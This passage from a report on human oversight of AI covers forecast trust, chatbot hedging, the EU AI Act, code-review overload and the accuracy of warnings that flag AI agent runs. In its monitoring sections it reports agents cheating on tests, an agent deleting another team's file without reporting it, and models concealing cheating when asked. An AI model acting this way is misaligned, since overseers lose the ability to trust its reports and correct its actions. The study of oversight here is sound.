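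The evidence that results affected drivers' trust and reliance is better. On days when drivers felt they had earned at least what the tool estimated, they trusted it more and were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it (p = 0.003). Even an accurate forecast of average earnings could therefore lose drivers' trust, because earnings will often fall below the average. Drivers said they had earned less than the estimate on 28% of days.

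A range should reduce the disappointment, because a poor day within it does not mean the forecast was wrong. Students who saw probabilities in the road-salting game did trust the forecasts more. But the models that best fitted the gig drivers' data included no such protective effect, although with so few drivers, one could easily have gone undetected.

Interviews with seven drivers suggest why the ranges may have disappointed some people. Three of the four who saw them said they focused to some extent on the optimistic figure. Two found it hard to imagine any driver earning as little as the pessimistic figure. The range described what drivers in general had earned, so a skilled driver might never have had such a bad hour. Another driver delivered by bicycle, which the estimates did not take into account. All of them compared the tool's figures with their own experience, which participants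 in the bus and weather games could not do.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Experience can also help people catch errors without any display of uncertainty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-abuse hotline who decided which reports to investigate. A program gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault caused some scores to be displayed incorrectly. The staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

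The hotline staff had the caller's account and other information about the family, so they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty score. The radiologists had less independent evidence, because the AI had analyzed the same image. A display of uncertainty might have added little at the hotline. If the program had calculated its confidence from the same faulty data, the display might even have reassured staff by showing high confidence in wrong scores.

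### Questions that people ask chatbots

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted precedents invented by an AI system. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how often people question chatbot answers in everyday use. They collected 489,283 answers, each with the user's next message. In about three quarters of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

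Another language model classified these replies. A reply counted as accepting the answer if the user carried on without questioning it, as checking it if the user asked for a source or confirmation, and as challenging it if the user said it was wrong or offered a correction. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin found that hedged wording made little difference to whether people checked or challenged an answer. After adjusting for the topic, the length of the answer, the model and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, people checked hedged answers slightly more but challenged them less, perhaps because a tentative claim leaves less to dispute.

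The effect may be weak partly because hedges are so common that readers cannot use them to pick out the doubtful answers. On Grok, xAI's chatbot, 62% of answers contained a hedge.

Users who want to check an answer may also have no link to follow. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the records omit some sources that users saw, and the search for references to authority also picked up some irrelevant phrases.

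These records can't show that hedges cause people to check, because chatbots may hedge more on hard questions, whose answers people would question anyway. The records also miss checking outside the conversation, such as the extra web searches that Kim and colleagues' participants reported. Someone who read a hedge, searched the web and came back satisfied would count as having accepted the answer. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the confirmation comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

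Whether people question an answer may depend more on their habits and the subject of the conversation than on the answer's wording. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. The wording and other features of an answer predicted the next reply only slightly better than chance, and less well than the topic and purpose of the conversation did.

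A chatbot company could measure the effect of hedges directly by adding them to randomly chosen answers and recording which links people open next. It would also need to know which answers were wrong, because more checking helps only if it leads people to the errors.

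## Consequences for human oversight of AI

The experiments matter most for people whose job is to supervise AI. Few of the experiments tested such people, so much of what we can conclude about oversight is inferred from studies of other people.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or identify people at a distance.

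The rule on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could change its accuracy, but the article does not require a confidence figure for each prediction. A provider could apparently meet the accuracy requirement by stating that a model is right 80% of the time, although an overseer who knows only that figure has to treat every prediction alike.

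The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If two people each accepted half of the wrong matches, both would accept a quarter of them if their mistakes were independent, but could accept as many as half if the same resemblances misled both.

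Deployers have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties applies yet, because EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the start date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers who follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

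The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn doctors about overreliance but cannot control how many patients a hospital gives each doctor. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective". One possible standard, based on the experiments rather than the Act, is how many wrong predictions overseers stop and how many right ones they reject.

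### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some protect human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for, and that requiring it makes matters worse because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will correct it, then blame that person when it fails.

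Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but in Green's view the people who chose the system were more responsible for the arrest. Green also cites a study of London police, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

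The empirical half of this argument is too sweeping. People may be able to correct a machine whenever they have good evidence of their own, which many participants in the experiments lacked. Staff at the child-welfare hotline had such evidence and were less likely to follow incorrect risk scores, but Green treats their case as an exception.

Some of the overrides that Green calls harmful may also reflect differences in values between judges and the software's designers. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. A judge who thinks releasing a dangerous defendant is worse than the designers assumed should detain people at lower levels of risk. This difference in values would not explain why, as Green reports, judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

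Oversight doesn't have to catch every error to be worthwhile. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people using an interface that forced them to reflect still accepted 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, but the AI acting alone would have carried out all of them. A fair evaluation compares outcomes with and without the overseer, and counts the correct predictions she overrides as well as the errors she catches.

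Green more convincingly criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with a machine as a sign of rubber-stamping. If 8 of a machine's 1,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect overseer will agree with it 992 times. Pressure to disagree more often would make her reject correct decisions.

Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. A score can still be useful under this rule, because a judge can give it some weight alongside other evidence, so that it changes the outcome only in close cases. This answers Green's objection that a score that never changes a decision is useless. The rule is workable in principle, though people may be unable to tell how much weight they are giving a score.

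The AI Act partly addresses the worry about blame because it places duties on providers and deployers, not just on the person overseeing the system. Green's last objection is that even perfect oversight would make it easier to defend uses of AI that are unjust regardless of their accuracy. The Act does not address this objection, and experiments on display formats cannot settle it.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

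Software development shows what happens to oversight when AI greatly increases the amount of work people have to approve. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally review before adding them to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

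The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The table shows these shares as approximate counts for every 100 pull requests submitted before the increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
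| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

A lack of human comments does not prove automation bias, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say. The company also deliberately moved much of its reviewing to AI, which covered about 84% of pull requests by the end of the period. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, so reviewers were not simply approving AI's work without checking it.

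The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers one company, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

Records from open-source projects also show gaps in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already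 only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas they got more when the changes were made without AI.

These records concern finished code. An agent that asks permission before each command interrupts its overseer more often but gives her less to read each time, so her approval rate could be higher or lower. A bad approval may also be harder to undo, because developers can reverse a code change more easily than recover a deleted file.

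Some code reviewers now use AI to decide where to focus. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers had used it to prioritise between changes and 13% to prioritise between pull requests. Overseers who work this way depend on the AI's warnings, so they need to know what those warnings mean.

### A warning on 1,000 agent runs

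Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, and a program flags suspicious runs for a person to check. The program catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common bad runs are.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, provides two realistic cheating rates. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The rates in everyday use may be quite different, and the warning's accuracy in this example is invented.

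| Expected number per 1,000 runs | 0.8% of runs are bad | 8% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 6.4 | 64 |
| Good runs flagged | 49.6 | 46 |
| **All flags** | **56** | **110** |
| Share of flags that are real | 11% | 58% |
| Bad runs missed | 1.6 | 16 |
| Chance that an unflagged run is bad | 0.17% | 1.8% |

A developer could accurately describe the warning as "80% sensitive" in both columns. An overseer might think this means a flagged run is 80% likely to be bad, when the chance is 11% in one case and 58% in the other. A natural frequency, such as "about 6 of today's 56 flags are real", gives her the number she needs and helps here for the same reason it helps with other probability problems.

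The two descriptions can lead to opposite decisions. As before, suppose a check costs 1 and a missed bad run costs 5, so she should check a run only if its chance of being bad is above 20%. If she reads the warning as 80%, she will check all 56 flags, at a cost of 56, and prevent losses of 32. If she reads "6 of 56", she will see that the checks would cost more than they save. At the higher rate, checking the 110 flags costs 110 and prevents losses of 320, so both descriptions lead her to check.

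If a bad run costs 100, she should check every flagged run at either rate. At the higher rate she should also check the unflagged runs, because 1.8% is above her new threshold of 1%. A warning that sorts runs into "flagged" and "clear" would encourage her to skip 890 runs that are worth checking.

How real overseers would respond to "6 of 56" is uncertain. In the road-salting game, many students who saw a low but important risk of frost waited too long to act, which suggests that overseers might dismiss the flags even when a bad run would do serious harm. Forensic clinicians became more cautious when they read a risk as a frequency, which suggests the opposite. An experiment could compare the two descriptions on the same runs while varying how much harm a bad run would do.

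### Design choices and their costs

The evidence supports four design choices, though none of them has strong support from studies of people supervising AI agents.

| Design choice | What studies have tested | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Put category boundaries at the decision threshold | People sometimes choose differently when a colour boundary separates two scores | That matching the boundary to the threshold improves oversight |
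| Show how many flags are real | Natural frequencies help people solve probability problems | That they help people supervise agents |
| Ask for the overseer's own view first, in rare high-stakes cases | Forced reflection reduced overreliance among volunteers judging meals | That it helps professionals whose AI is seldom wrong |
| Test displays on cases where the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy concealed large differences in how people handled errors | That people find rare errors in real work as often as planted ones |

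A colour boundary that suits one team may not suit another. A run with a 10% chance of being bad should be green for a prototype team whose threshold is 20%, and red for a payments team whose threshold is 1%. Printing the percentage beside the colour would help both teams, but it would make the screen more crowded.

A company has to keep checking flags to show how many are real. If 0.8% of runs are bad, the number of real flags will usually vary between 2 and 12 a day, so an average over several weeks is more reliable than yesterday's count. The company also has to check some unflagged runs to find the bad ones that the warning misses. If it checks 100 unflagged runs a day, it will find a bad one only about once every six days.

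Asking overseers for their own view first takes time and can lead them to reject correct work. If the gains and losses that Buçinca and colleagues found also held for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, this step would prevent 0.95 errors per 100 decisions and cause 4.75. It would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were more than five times as bad as those it caused. Designers should therefore reserve it for high-stakes cases, plus some chosen at random to catch some of the AI's confident mistakes.

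To estimate an 80% detection rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 62 bad runs. If 0.8% of runs are bad, they would have to collect about 7,700 ordinary runs to get that many, so they will usually have to plant errors. They should also include correct runs to measure underreliance. The test may still overestimate how many errors people catch in practice, because people who see an error in half of the test cases may look harder than people who see one in every 125 runs.

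### What a display cannot repair

A better display format will not correct a wrong number. Suppose a company measures "6 of 56" with one model, then switches to another that behaves badly ten times as often. Until someone repeats the measurement, the screen will still show an 11% chance that a flag is real, when the true chance is 58%. Given the displayed figure, an overseer who loses 5 from each bad run would sensibly ignore the flags, saving 110 a day on checks but losing 320 from the bad runs those checks would have caught.

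The risk is greater if the display depends on what an agent reports about its own work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An agent that conceals a shortcut may also report high confidence, so designers need to base warnings on evidence such as logs and test results, and check those warnings against known cases.

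An overseer who can't judge a case also gains little from an accurate warning. If a bad run costs 5 and she would recognise only one in ten of the bad runs she checked, a check would save at most 0.5 on average. If the check itself costs 1, it would never be worth doing. Green argues that this problem is built into oversight, because agencies adopt algorithms that outperform people and then ask people to find the algorithms' mistakes.

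Finding a mistake can be easier than doing the task. A programmer can test code faster than she could have written it, and participants in the puzzle experiment could reject a wrong piece once they had a description of it. If no such check exists, the company needs a more expert overseer or a better source of evidence.

The overseer's time is also limited. If each check takes six minutes and she has three hours a day, she can check 30 runs. With 56 flags and no way to rank them, she would find about 3.4 of the 6.4 real problems. A probability on each flag could help her choose which 30 to check, but 26 would still go unchecked. To have every flag checked, the company would need to add overseers or limit its agents to about 535 runs a day (about 270 if 8% of runs were bad).

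He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity the way they plan output. Companies would set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that nobody has read. Managers would then choose what goes unreviewed instead of leaving that choice to whoever is busiest, though reviewers would not work any faster.

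Green would require government agencies to settle such questions before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. It could leave a decision mainly or wholly to a trustworthy algorithm if the decision needed little human discretion, but would keep people in charge where discretion mattered. These requirements would slow the adoption of useful systems, and evidence from a trial might not hold once the workload grew. An agency could reduce that risk by running the trial with its own staff, at their normal pace, and repeating it whenever the model or the number of cases changed.
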